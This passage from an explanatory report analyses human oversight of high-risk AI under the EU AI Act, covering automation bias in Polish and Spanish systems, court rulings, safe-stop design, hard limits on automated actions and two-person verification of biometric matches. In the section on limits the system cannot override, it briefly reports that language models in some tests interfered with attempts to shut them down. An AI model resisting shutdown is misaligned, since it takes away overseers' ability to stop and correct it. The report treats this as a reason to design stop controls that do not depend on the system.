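Polish counsellors had to type a justification to change a proposed profile but not to accept it, and the software displayed a reminder that it recorded every change. The Dutch Data Protection Authority cites a counsellor who recalled a trainer warning staff not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would "have to explain themselves". Counsellors also had little time to form their own view. The average interview took 5.2 minutes in December 2014, or about 20 seconds per question,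 and each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people.

VioGén had a similar imbalance. Martínez Cristóbal reports that officers who disagreed with the score had to write an additional report, even though their units were already overloaded.

Time targets penalize staff for overriding a system when each override requires written reasons. Suppose a housing benefit handler reviews 36 recommendations a day at ten minutes each, and writing reasons for an override takes another eight minutes. Five overrides add 40 minutes, enough time for four reviews. A manager who counts completed claims will think she is slow, although she may be the only handler in the office who reads the files.

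Fear of blame can also discourage officials from overriding the system. Martínez Cristóbal argues that an official who overrides it answers alone for any harm, while people treat harm from obeying it as a flaw in the protocol or a statistical margin of error. This argument is based on documents and theories of bureaucracy rather than measurements of how officials weigh blame, but a simple calculation shows how strong the effect could be.

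Let *p* be the handler's estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong. A wrong override brings her blame *B*ₒ, a wrong acceptance brings blame *B*ₐ, and writing reasons costs *c*. If she considers only her own interests, she will override when:

*p* > (*c* + *B*ₒ) / (*B*ₐ + *B*ₒ)

Suppose a wrong override causes a handler 10 units of trouble, a wrong acceptance 2, and writing the reasons for an override 1. She will override only if she is more than 92% sure that the recommendation is wrong. Removing the need for written reasons would lower that threshold to 83%. Keeping that requirement but raising the blame for a wrong acceptance to 10 units would lower it to 55%. The numbers are invented, and most handlers care about more than their own comfort. Still, where blame is this unequal, an agency that only simplifies the form will leave most of the problem in place.

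An agency also needs written reasons to tell whether a handler overrode an output because they found a payslip or because they dislike the claimant. The Dutch Data Protection Authority recommends that staff be able to justify accepting an output as well as rejecting it. It also recommends that they need not fear punishment for a mistake, although the organisation should still check the quality of their work. It adds that monitoring can discourage people from questioning an algorithm. An agency could also allow extra time for overrides in its targets, which would add little time overall if overrides are as rare as they appear to be from the figures.

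Training people about automation bias would not change these pressures. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) identifies four kinds of factors that shaped oversight in the Polish offices, relating to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. According to the study, earlier research had concentrated on people's cognitive limitations.

Martínez Cristóbal concludes from VioGén and RisCanvi that the Act's oversight mandate is ineffective in practice. This conclusion is premature because the high-risk duties do not yet apply to either system. Some of the conditions Martínez Cristóbal describes, such as staff having no time to review outputs, might breach Article 26 once those duties apply. The evidence is better read as a warning about giving officials the formal power to override outputs with little practical ability to use it.

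### How courts treat nominal involvement

The EU's Court of Justice has considered how people use a score in practice, as well as who formally makes the decision. In the SCHUFA case mentioned earlier (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from the German credit agency. The agency argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that the score counted as the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

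The Court wanted to close the gap that would exist if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. The applicant could then ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender would not have one, and the agency that did would not have to give it. Similarly, if a benefits office's handlers nearly always follow the system's recommendations, those recommendations might be lawful only under one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR.

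The Court did not specify what counts as "strongly". A high rate of agreement would help a claimant, but an agency could reply that its handlers had reached the same conclusions independently. The claimant would then need the same additional data that an auditor would need.

Before the SCHUFA judgment, a law professor told AlgorithmWatch that Article 22 of the GDPR had "a big hole" for tools like RisCanvi that inform a decision without binding anyone. The judgment narrowed that gap, but decisions about prisoners may fall under the EU's Law Enforcement Directive instead of the GDPR. Article 11 of the directive has a similar rule on decisions based solely on automated processing, but the judgment did not interpret it.

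National courts have addressed similar questions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement in deactivating drivers' accounts for alleged fraud was much more than symbolic. The Dutch Data Protection Authority cites an Austrian ruling that organisations must train and instruct their evaluators not to adopt an algorithm's results uncritically.

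Ligue des droits humains (C-817/19), decided in June 2022, shows what a court may expect of a genuine review. It concerned the EU directive under which authorities compare air passengers' data with databases and risk criteria. The directive requires a person to review each match before the authorities act on it. The Court added that member states must give reviewers clear and precise rules and objective criteria, and that authorities must, where appropriate, prefer the result of the human review to the automated one. It also ruled out self-learning systems that change the assessment criteria without human intervention, partly because it might be impossible to explain why such a system had flagged a passenger.

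The Court noted that human review found at least five out of six people flagged by the automated processing in 2018 and 2019 to be false matches. Reviewers therefore rejected more than 80% of the matches, while officials in Poland and Spain changed about 5% of outputs or fewer. The tasks differ, but one likely reason for the gap is what happens by default. A passenger match has no effect until a reviewer confirms it, so rejecting matches is an ordinary part of the job, whereas a VioGén score stands unless an officer makes the effort to change it.

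In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. None of these judgments interprets Article 14, but they suggest that an agency accused of nominal oversight should expect questions about what its reviewers could see, change and explain.

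### Coming to a halt in a safe state

A stop button is useful only if stopping leaves people safe. This is easy for some systems. If the agency halts its housing benefit system, it can keep paying every tenant the current amount and postpone all repayment demands. But if the halt also froze payments, some tenants would soon be unable to pay their rent. The provider therefore has to decide what should keep running when the system is stopped.

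In other settings, switching the system off is dangerous. Suppose an AI system controls a large battery that is feeding 100 megawatts into an electricity grid, where supply must match demand at every moment. If the stop button cuts the output to zero, the sudden loss may cause other equipment to disconnect to protect itself. Freezing the output avoids this, but if the battery holds only 50 megawatt-hours, it will be empty in half an hour. A safer halt would hold the output steady, pass control to a simpler conventional controller and show the operator how many minutes remain to find another supply.

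Switching off a patient monitor that uses AI to detect dangerous heart rhythms can put the patient at risk, because nurses who hear no alarm may assume that the patient is well. The fallback could be basic alarms at fixed limits for heart rate and oxygen, a conspicuous notice that rhythm detection is off, and a nurse who checks the patient in person. If the hospital has reduced its night staff because the monitor works so well, it may not have a nurse available for these checks.

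In one of AESIA's running examples, a sensor fault leads a smart insulin pump to propose the wrong dose. The patient needs to be able to stop the automatic dosing. But people with type 1 diabetes need insulin continuously, and stopping the pump altogether could make them seriously ill within hours. A safe stop would return the pump to a basic rate that a doctor set in advance, and the patient should have an injection pen as a backup.

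A working stop control does not help if the fallback fails. The EDPS discusses the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automated flight-control software, MCAS, sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. Two of these aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report on the second crash, the pilots switched off the electric motor that MCAS acted through, but then could not adjust the aircraft's trim by hand. Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft, but a provider could make the same mistake by testing the stop button but not what people must do after pressing it.

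Stopping the system also leaves its earlier outputs in place. If the benefits system began misreading back pay on Monday and a supervisor stopped it on Thursday, someone would have to find and reverse three days of decisions. Someone would also have to decide when it was safe to restart. Point (e) mentions neither task, so the provider should cover both in its instructions.

### Reaction time and actions that nobody can undo

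The EDPS points out that human intervention works only if the operator has enough time to react and an interface that helps. For a system that acts by itself, the damage before a halt depends on its speed:

actions before the halt = actions per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to decide + minutes to stop)

Suppose a benefits system issues 20 repayment orders a minute. A supervisor takes ten minutes to notice a problem, four to decide what to do and one to stop the system. By then it has issued 300 orders. An instantaneous stop button would have prevented only 20 of them. Limiting the system to two orders a minute would have reduced the total to 30. Holding every order for an hour before sending it would have prevented any from reaching claimants.

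A delay helps only if somebody is likely to notice the problem before the delay ends, so an hour's delay is little use for an error that shows up in monthly statistics.

The oversight an action needs also depends on whether it can be undone. The agency can refund a deduction, although the claimant may have borrowed money in the meantime, but it cannot undo an eviction that followed from the deduction. When an action could cause irreversible harm, a person should approve it before it takes effect. Article 14 does not say this explicitly, but Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to match the system's risks and autonomy, and a veto that people can use only after the harm is done hardly matches a serious risk.

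### Limits that the system cannot override

Some safeguards should work without anyone having to react. Recital 73 calls for built-in constraints that the system cannot override, and the EDPS recommends guardrails that halt or modify a system's actions in conditions it cannot handle. The recital, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, also calls for the system to be "responsive to the human operator".

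In the benefits office, the payment software could refuse any repayment order above €500 that lacks a handler's approval, and any batch of more than 100 orders in an hour. These limits should sit in separate software that the AI system has no permission to change. Instructing a language model not to exceed €500 would be a much weaker safeguard, because the model would have to follow the instruction every time.

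Recitals are not binding, but this matters little for the stop function, because a system that could block its own stop control would not meet the binding requirement in point (e). In some tests, language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so the stop control should work without relying on the system to carry out the command. The recital matters more for other limits, such as caps on amounts or speed, because Article 14 never mentions them.

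### When the agency can no longer do the work by hand

The power not to use a system depends in practice on having people who can do its work. Suppose that assessing a claim by hand takes 40 minutes. The housing benefit system makes 360 recommendations a day, so replacing it would take 240 hours a day, or 40 handlers who each have six hours for casework. An agency with four handlers could process only 36 claims a day. It could safely postpone the repayment demands, but stopping a system that assessed new applications would leave people waiting for money they needed.

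An organisation can lose skills as well as staff. Martínez Cristóbal warns that officials who constantly delegate their analysis to a system gradually lose the ability to do it themselves. New handlers may never have learned to calculate a claim without the software.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests regularly giving staff decisions to make without the algorithm, mainly to keep them alert. This would also preserve their skills. But assessing 5% of the agency's claims by hand, or 18 claims a day, would take 12 hours of work and occupy two handlers full time. The agency would still need a plan for a longer stoppage, such as borrowing trained staff from another office and deciding in advance which claims come first.

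An agency with no plan for processing claims without the system has a reason not to look for problems, because finding a serious one could require it to suspend the system, which would leave thousands of claims unprocessed.

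## Two-person verification of biometric identifications

Article 14 mostly leaves open whether a person must approve an output before it takes effect, but Article 14(5) requires two people to confirm a remote biometric identification before the deployer acts on it. Overriding the identification afterwards would be too late for someone guards had already detained.

A football club that has banned 300 people from its stadium might install ceiling cameras that compare every spectator's face with photos of the banned people. Data protection law might well forbid this, and the Act's classification of a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful. But if the club could lawfully use the cameras, Article 14(5) would apply each time the system matched a spectator to a photo.

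### Which systems the rule covers

Article 14(5) covers the systems in point 1(a) of Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) divide the definition of these systems into three conditions. The system must be intended to identify people, do so without their active involvement, and compare their biometric data with a reference database. The club's ceiling cameras meet all three. A system that searches for the writer of a fraudulent message by their typing rhythm would also meet them, because biometric data includes voice, gait and keystrokes as well as faces.

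One-to-one checks, such as a passport gate comparing a traveller's face with the photo in the passport's chip, fall outside the rule. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 3 High-Risk AI Systems Referred to in Article 6(2)* reproduces the exclusion, which covers systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. The European Commission, citing Recital 17, says lawmakers excluded these checks because they are likely to have a minor impact on fundamental rights compared with systems that can process many people without their involvement. If the same gate also searched for the traveller's face in a criminal database, that search would count as remote biometric identification.

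Article 14(5) covers only "remote" identification, so some systems that compare a face with many photos fall outside it. Under the draft guidelines, a face scanner at the stadium entrance that looks for banned fans is not "remote", because spectators have to step in front of it. Nor is a police search that compares a custody photo with a database of known faces, although both systems can pick out the wrong person. The club could therefore avoid Article 14(5) by moving its cameras from the ceiling to the turnstiles, even though a wrongly identified fan would miss the game either way.

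### What the two people have to do

In the European Commission's consolidated text, the oversight measures must "ensure" that the deployer takes "no action or decision" based on an identification before two people have confirmed it. This requirement is stricter than Article 14(4), whose five abilities apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". It is also broad, because sending a steward to ask a spectator for proof of identity is an action even if the steward lets them go a minute later. The simplest way for a provider to comply is to have the software withhold each alert from the stewards until two reviewers have confirmed it.

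The Act does not define "separately". At a minimum, each person must examine the match and reach a conclusion, so a supervisor who countersigns without opening the images has not verified anything. It is less clear whether the second reviewer may see the first one's answer. A provider could argue that two people who each press "confirm" have acted separately, even if the second knew the first one's decision. That reading fits the wording but would undermine the purpose of the second review, which is to catch the first reviewer's mistakes.

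"Confirmed" requires a positive answer, so "I can't tell" does not count. The article does not cover disagreement between the two people. Because it requires "at least two", the club might ask a third person when the first two disagree and act on two confirmations out of three. The wording does not clearly rule this out, but this practice weakens the check considerably, as the arithmetic below shows.

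Both people need "the necessary competence, training and authority", which are three of the four things that Article 26(2) requires for overseers generally. Authority has to include the power to reject a match. A junior steward lacks that power if the head of security can ignore a rejection and ask someone more willing to confirm the match. Competence is harder to establish, especially for unusual biometrics. Most people can try to compare two faces, but a reviewer checking a keystroke match may have little to rely on except the system's own statistics.

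Recital 73, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, makes the rule easier to meet. The two people may come from one or more organisations, and one may be the system's operator. The club could therefore use its camera operator and an employee of a security firm. The recital adds that the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that automatically recording the separate verifications in the system's logs could be enough. Using the operator is convenient, but an operator who has spent an hour looking for a particular person may be hoping for a match.

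Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a system for remote biometric identification need only be able to record when each use started and ended, which reference database it searched, which input data led to a match, and who verified the result. It need not record each reviewer's answer, the time they took or what was on their screens. An inspector could learn from a minimal log that two named people had verified a match, but not that the second had confirmed it one second after the first. A provider that wants to prove that its reviewers worked separately should also record the missing details.

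### The exception for police, migration and borders

The two-person requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. These areas account for the main public uses of remote biometric identification, so the exception could remove much of the rule's practical effect.

A police force cannot exempt itself from two-person verification, because a law has to make that judgement. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* therefore treat two-person verification as the default, even for live police searches, unless EU or national law disapplies it.

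The Act does not name any laws that fit this description, so a deployer has to check the legislation for its own country and purpose. Nor does the Act specify how clearly a law must express the judgement. The EU's passenger data rules, discussed earlier, require a person to review each match before authorities act, but do not mention a second reviewer. If a national law on police face searches were worded like that, the police would seem to have only a weak argument that lawmakers had implicitly rejected a second check, particularly if the law predates the Act, because a legislature that never considered requiring two reviewers can hardly have found the requirement disproportionate.

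The Act generally bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding certain crime victims or preventing a terrorist attack. A member state that wants to use these exceptions must pass a law with detailed rules, which the Commission suggests could cover minimum reliability, thresholds and accuracy rates. This law would be an obvious place to keep or disapply the two-person requirement. Member states may also adopt stricter rules than the Act's, both for real-time identification and for searches of recordings.

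Speed is the best reason for an exception, since a missing child filmed on a station concourse may be gone within a minute. But if each review takes 20 seconds, two people working at the same time need no longer than one. The main difficulty is having a second trained person available, which is harder for a rural police station at night than for a national control room. A proportionate law might exempt the rural station's urgent searches and keep the second check for a detective who searches recorded footage and has days to decide.

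The rule applies in full to the police unless a law exempts them. It applies to deployers outside the four areas regardless of any such exemption. These deployers include the football club and, among the Commission's examples, broadcasters that search their archives for public figures and a private company with a voice database. Misidentifying a politician in old footage is usually less serious than arresting the wrong person, so if many countries use the exception, the strictest check could end up protecting people from some of the less harmful mistakes.

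### Separate bans on relying on a match alone

Police who are exempt from two-person verification still cannot act against someone solely because of a match. Article 5(3) prohibits this for live searches and Article 26(10) for searches of recordings, which the Act calls "post-remote" identification. Neither ban has an exception for disproportionate burdens.

| | Article 14(5) | Article 5(3) | Article 26(10) |
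|---|---|---|---|
| Who it binds | Deployers generally, through measures the provider must identify | Police using live identification in public places | Police using identification on recordings |
| What it restricts | Any action or decision based on the identification | Decisions with an adverse legal effect | Decisions with an adverse legal effect |
| What it requires | Confirmation by two people | Something beyond the system's output | Something beyond the system's output |
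| Can a law disapply it as disproportionate? | Yes, in the four areas | No | No |
| When it applies | From 2 December 2027 | Since 2 February 2025 | From 2 December 2027 |

The European Commission expects the "something beyond" to be more than an officer's agreement that two photos show the same person. Its example of a breach is police arresting and imprisoning someone because of a face match "without any further checks", such as whether the person was somewhere else at the time. The Commission says that the ban on decisions that rest on the software alone applies in addition to Article 14.

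This is the better interpretation because checking the photos again and checking an alibi can reveal different mistakes. Two reviewers may notice that the ears differ, but if the suspect looks very like the person in the footage, only outside evidence such as a work record or phone location is likely to clear them. The bans therefore protect people who resemble the person in the footage in a way that Article 14(5) does not. But they bind only the police, so under these provisions the football club could eject a look-alike after two confirmations without investigating further.

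Article 26(10) also requires police to get authorisation from a court or an administrative authority for targeted searches of recordings for a person suspected or convicted of a crime, such as tracking a known suspect through a city's cameras. They must get it no later than 48 hours after starting the search. They need no authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the offence, such as when they run a burglar's face from a doorbell camera against their database. However, they may first attach the wrong name to a face at this step. For one such search, the European Commission says investigators must corroborate the ranked candidates with other evidence. Police must also document each use of the system in the case file and report on their use every year.

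### Wrongful arrests

The best-known failures come from the United States, where the Act does not apply. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports on Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested in Kentucky in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he was not at the bank when someone presented the check. He is suing the detective, whom he accuses of relying solely on a face match.

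In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit, holding that the US Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" and that the detective did not have immunity at this stage of the case. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. The principle is close to the European bans, though it comes from a constitution rather than a product-safety law.

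According to the complaint, the police department's own policy already allowed officers to use face recognition for leads but not to establish identity. If so, the department had the right rule and the detective did not follow it. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes the same failure in Florida, where police treated candidate results as probable cause for arrest instead of as leads to investigate.

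CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. This count does not give an error rate, because it omits the total number of searches and any wrongful arrests not traced to a face match. The cases do show that a check of evidence beyond the photos was missing. Osorio's whereabouts cleared him, and a second officer comparing the same two photos would not have known where he was.

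### How well people match unfamiliar faces

People easily recognise friends and relatives, even in bad photos, so they tend to overestimate how well they can compare strangers' faces. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that the average observer gets 10–30% of these comparisons wrong, depending on the test. Individual accuracy ranges from near perfect to little better than guessing.

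White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, tested thirty officers at the Sydney passport office who match faces to photos as part of their job. Students came to the officers' desks one at a time with ID codes that brought up a photo on the officer's laptop, and the officer had ten seconds to decide whether it showed the student. The officers wrongly rejected 6% of valid photos and accepted 14% of photos that showed somebody else.

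The task was easier than real work in some ways. The photos were only a few days old, and the researchers had chosen each "impostor" from only 17 people of the same sex. A real impostor can look for a passport whose owner resembles them, and a face recognition system can search a million photos for the most similar face.

In a later test with pairs of photos, 27 officers were no more accurate overall than 38 students, although the officers took much longer. The officers averaged 79.2% on a standard face-matching test, against 81.3% for the general population, a difference that could be due to chance. They had been in the job for more than eight years on average, but length of service did not predict accuracy in any of the tests. White and colleagues suggest that officers do not learn from experience because they rarely find out when they were wrong.

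Article 14(5) does not cover one-to-one checks like these, but a reviewer who opens an alert also has to compare two faces. Reviewing a list of candidates is harder. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) gave people a passport photo and the eight most similar faces that commercial software had found among more than a million. On half the lists, the researchers had replaced the least similar face with an older photo of the passport holder.

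Untrained students were right on only 45% of the lists for adults and 39% for children. Passport officers who used the software at work did no better than untrained people. Specialist examiners, who compare faces in suspected fraud cases, did better by 20 percentage points, but were probably still wrong on a substantial share of lists, and only seven of them were tested. The software has improved since 2015, which helps when the right person is in the database, but when that person is missing, a better search may produce a more convincing look-alike.

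A club that appointed two reviewers with ten years' experience and a certificate would appear to meet the requirement for "competence, training and authority", but neither the experience nor the certificate would show that they could do the task. Nearly all the passport officers had taken a short course that taught them to compare faces feature by feature. *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad* reports that courses lasting hours or days improve performance by around 6% or not at all.

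Selection looks more promising. Some of the passport officers scored 100% and others below 70%, and people tend to get similar results when they repeat a test. A deployer could test applicants on face pairs with known answers and appoint those who do best. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* describes a test built for this purpose from real passport photos and candidate lists. The Act does not require such a test, but it would be much better evidence of competence than a job title.

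### How a displayed match changes people's judgement

A reviewer under Article 14(5) compares two faces only after the system has proposed that they match. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured how much such a proposal influences people's judgments. They showed volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some saw only the faces, while others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", that supposedly came from a computer or from another human. Each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest, so the labels contained no useful information.

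| Label | Different people accepted as the same | Same person correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The labels changed how much similarity people required before calling two faces a match, but did not measurably reduce their ability to tell the faces apart. This differs from the lapse of attention behind many cases of automation bias and suggests that telling reviewers to look harder would not remove the effect. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018), labels influenced people who had been told to ignore them.

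Labels attributed to a human had almost exactly the same effect as those attributed to a computer, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces. This matters for two-person verification because a second reviewer who can see that a colleague has confirmed the match is in the same position as the volunteers who saw the label "same person".

*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* reports that when masks covered part of the faces, volunteers became less accurate and relied more on the algorithm, but remained just as confident. Stadium cameras often capture blurred or partly hidden faces, and a reviewer's confidence would then be a poor guide to whether the match is right. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that hurrying also increases reliance on the system.

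The way a system presents its result can help reviewers judge it. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, gave people the real output of a highly accurate system. Those who saw only "match" or "no match" were as accurate as those who saw a similarity score, but they leaned towards answering "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. No participant was as accurate as the system, which got every pair right. Human reviewers can therefore also reject correct matches, and requiring two reviewers to confirm a match makes this more likely.

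### What a second reviewer adds

If each reviewer accepts a false match with probability 0.2 and their mistakes are independent, both would accept it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Adding a second reviewer would therefore reduce the share of false matches that are wrongly confirmed from 20% to 4%.

Mistakes are seldom independent. The correlation *r* measures how far two reviewers' answers go together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. For two reviewers with the same *p*:

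P(both accept a false match) = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

With *r* = 0.5, this gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, three times the figure for independent reviewers. With *r* = 1 it is 0.20, and the second reviewer makes no difference.

The second check also reduces the share of true matches that are confirmed. If each reviewer confirms a true match 90% of the time, two independent reviewers both confirm it 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. If their decisions are correlated at *r* = 0.5, this rises to 85.5%, because they more often miss the same matches.

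Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many alerts are false. With large crowds, most of them can be. Suppose the club's cameras scan a million faces in a season, wrongly match one in 10,000, and correctly recognise ten banned fans. That produces 100 false alerts and ten correct ones.

| Check before stewards act | False alerts confirmed (of 100) | True alerts confirmed (of 10) | Share of confirmed alerts that are right |
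|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| One reviewer | 20 | 9 | 31% |
| Two reviewers, independent | 4 | 8.1 | 67% |
| Two reviewers, *r* = 0.5 | 12 | 8.6 | 42% |
| Two out of three reviewers, independent | 10.4 | 9.7 | 48% |

Even with an error rate of one in 10,000, the stewards would be wrong ten times out of eleven without any review. Two independent reviewers help a great deal, but a third of the people they confirm are still innocent spectators. If the reviewers' errors are correlated, most of the people they confirm are innocent.

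In the last row, the club asks a third person whenever two disagree. This loses hardly any true matches, but it confirms more than twice as many false ones as accepting the first rejection would. That may be reasonable when searching for a missing child, but it is hard to defend when ejecting people from a stadium. The provider should specify in its instructions which approach to use.

### Why two reviewers make the same mistakes

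Showing the second reviewer the first reviewer's verdict makes their errors more correlated, though perhaps only slightly. In Howard and colleagues' experiment, people accepted 19% of false matches without a label and 25% when told that someone had judged the faces to be the same. If the first reviewer accepts 19% of false matches and the second accepts 25% of those, both accept about 4.8%, compared with 3.6% if the second had not seen the verdict. If all pairs are equally difficult, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08. The effect could be stronger at work, where the verdict might come from a respected colleague or superior rather than an anonymous label.

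A larger problem is that reviewers who never meet can still make the same mistakes, because some false alerts are harder to recognise than others. Suppose that 80 of the club's 100 false alerts are easy, and each reviewer accepts 5% of them. The other 20 involve close look-alikes, and each reviewer accepts 80% of those. Each reviewer still accepts 20% of the false alerts overall. But on average both reviewers will accept the same 13 false alerts, made up of 0.2 easy cases and 12.8 look-alikes. Their decisions therefore have a correlation of about 0.56, even though neither reviewer influences the other.

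Face recognition produces such cases by design, because it searches for the faces most similar to the one in the footage. Howard and colleagues also note that people and algorithms may be misled by similar features, so some of the software's mistakes will be particularly hard for people to detect. More reviewers of the same kind would do little to help someone who really resembles a banned fan. The stewards would have to ask politely for identification before doing anything else.

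Other influences are easier to remove. If both reviewers work from a shared screen, the second can see where the first zooms in and hear their comments. If both see the same ranked list, they will probably start with the top candidate and judge the others against it. A score of 98% sways both towards a match. The provider can limit these influences by giving each reviewer a separate screen with the two images and no score, rank or earlier verdict, and by locking each answer before revealing the other. Reviewers who need a similarity score to interpret the match could see it after giving a first answer.

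Experiments suggest that combining judgements helps. Howard and colleagues cite work by Dowsett and Burton in which pairs of people matched faces better than individuals, although the pairs either did no better than their stronger member or gained less than they would have if their errors were independent. In forensic research that Howard and colleagues also cite, accuracy improved when specialists judged the faces without seeing the algorithm's answer and a third party then combined the results. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* found that even combining several decisions by the same person improves performance. One person answering twice would not satisfy Article 14(5), but when time allows, asking each reviewer to look again later could make both more reliable.

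A second reviewer can also make the first one careless. If both assume the other will catch any mistake, each might accept 30% of false matches instead of 20%. With a correlation of 0.5, they would jointly accept 19.5%, nearly as many as one careful person alone.

Deployers can test whether reviewers' mistakes are correlated by planting false matches among the real alerts. Suppose the club plants 200 over a season, and each of its two reviewers accepts 40. If their mistakes were independent, both reviewers would accept about eight of the same false matches. If they both accept 24, the correlation is 0.5, and the club should look at what they share, such as a screen, a score or a habit of asking each other. The test works only if the system records each reviewer's answer, which Article 12 does not expressly require.

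## How effective oversight is specified, tested and enforced

The football club can measure how often its reviewers go wrong by planting false matches, but this does not establish what error rate would make their oversight ineffective. Article 14(1) requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system, and the Act does not define "effectively" or set a minimum standard for it. Standards bodies, regulators and researchers are now trying to define effective oversight and set such a standard.

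### What "effective" could mean

Fink's three markers of what an overseer needs, mentioned earlier, are authority, comprehension and working environment. A 2024 paper by Sarah Sterz and colleagues describes similar needs. As Gaube and colleagues summarise it, people can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise when action is needed and have enough control, or causal influence, to carry it out. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) use the same paper to list what designers can change: the technology, the choice and training of overseers, and their working conditions.

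A benefits office that fails one of these lists would usually fail the other too. For example, a case handler might have four minutes per claim and no time to open the wage records. On Fink's account, her working environment is inadequate, while on Sterz's, the lack of time leaves her without the understanding she needs to see that a recommendation is wrong.

Gaube and colleagues define effectiveness by results instead. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, and it can do this in three increasingly demanding ways:

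- **Handover:** a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence.
- **Error detection:** a person identifies inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them.
- **Synergy:** the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

Synergy is a demanding standard, and the claims handlers in the earlier example did not meet it. They decided 80% of claims correctly alone and 86% with the system, which was right 90% of the time on its own. The system helped them, but they would have made fewer mistakes by accepting every recommendation.

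Article 14 does not clearly require synergy, because its stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks. The most workable reading combines the two approaches by treating reduced harm as the goal, and authority, understanding and time as the conditions that providers and deployers can create to reach it. If an office meets every condition but still misses most errors, its oversight is not effective.

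Harm reduction is harder to observe than a training certificate because it depends on what would have happened without the overseer. A benefits agency can estimate it by having someone re-examine a random sample of claims and count the wrong outcomes before and after the handler's review. The agency should also consider how serious the errors were, since a wrong demand for €2,300 matters more than one for €20.

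Someone also has to look at results across many cases. Gaube and colleagues call this the systemic layer of oversight and add a compliance layer, in which, for example, a hospital officer orders retraining after reports from patients. Testing case handlers does not show whether anyone is doing these other jobs.

### The draft standard on human oversight

A harmonised standard turns legal requirements into technical specifications. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including human oversight. Providers that follow a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal get a presumption of conformity, so an authority that thinks their system breaks the law has to prove it.

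The draft standard for human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is mainly for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to the British standards body BSI's web page *AI trustworthiness framework*. The presumption of conformity would therefore help a software company show that its product meets Article 14, but would not show that a welfare agency had assigned enough competent people under Article 26.

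DIN, the German standards body, has published the draft's table of contents in its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The draft sorts oversight measures into three categories. The examples below, which are not from the draft, apply these categories to a benefits office.

| Category in the draft | Example |
|---|---|
| Retrospective review | A supervisor re-examines some of last week's repayment orders |
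| Alert-triggered intervention | The system flags a claim involving back pay, and a handler decides it |
| Continuous monitoring | A supervisor watches the system issue orders and can halt it |

Retrospective review cannot prevent the first wrong order, so it suits decisions the agency can reverse. Alerts protect only against problems the system can detect.

The contents also include clauses on the reaction timeframe and on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The drafters evidently accept that people cannot always step in quickly enough. Other clauses cover overload and conflict, and limits on residual risk when the provider leaves measures to the deployer. These topics are promising because a provider can easily assume that a reviewer will have more time than the deployer will pay for.

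The draft has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it. Laux and Ruschemeier feared that providers would meet this duty by adding a paragraph to the manual, and a serious testing requirement would prevent that. Whether the draft's clause is strict enough depends on the kind of test it requires, because a questionnaire about automation bias and an experiment with wrong recommendations could both count.

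For remote biometric identification, the draft covers technical ways to prevent unreviewed identifications, reviewers' competence and "manual reviewer independence mechanisms". Article 14(5) requires two people to verify a match "separately" but does not specify whether the second reviewer may see the first one's answer, which a standard could settle.

### When the standard might take effect

The draft is not yet a harmonised standard. DIN published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The European Parliament's research service reported on 21 October that only one harmonised standard for the Act, on providers' quality management systems, had appeared and that the rest were still in development. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

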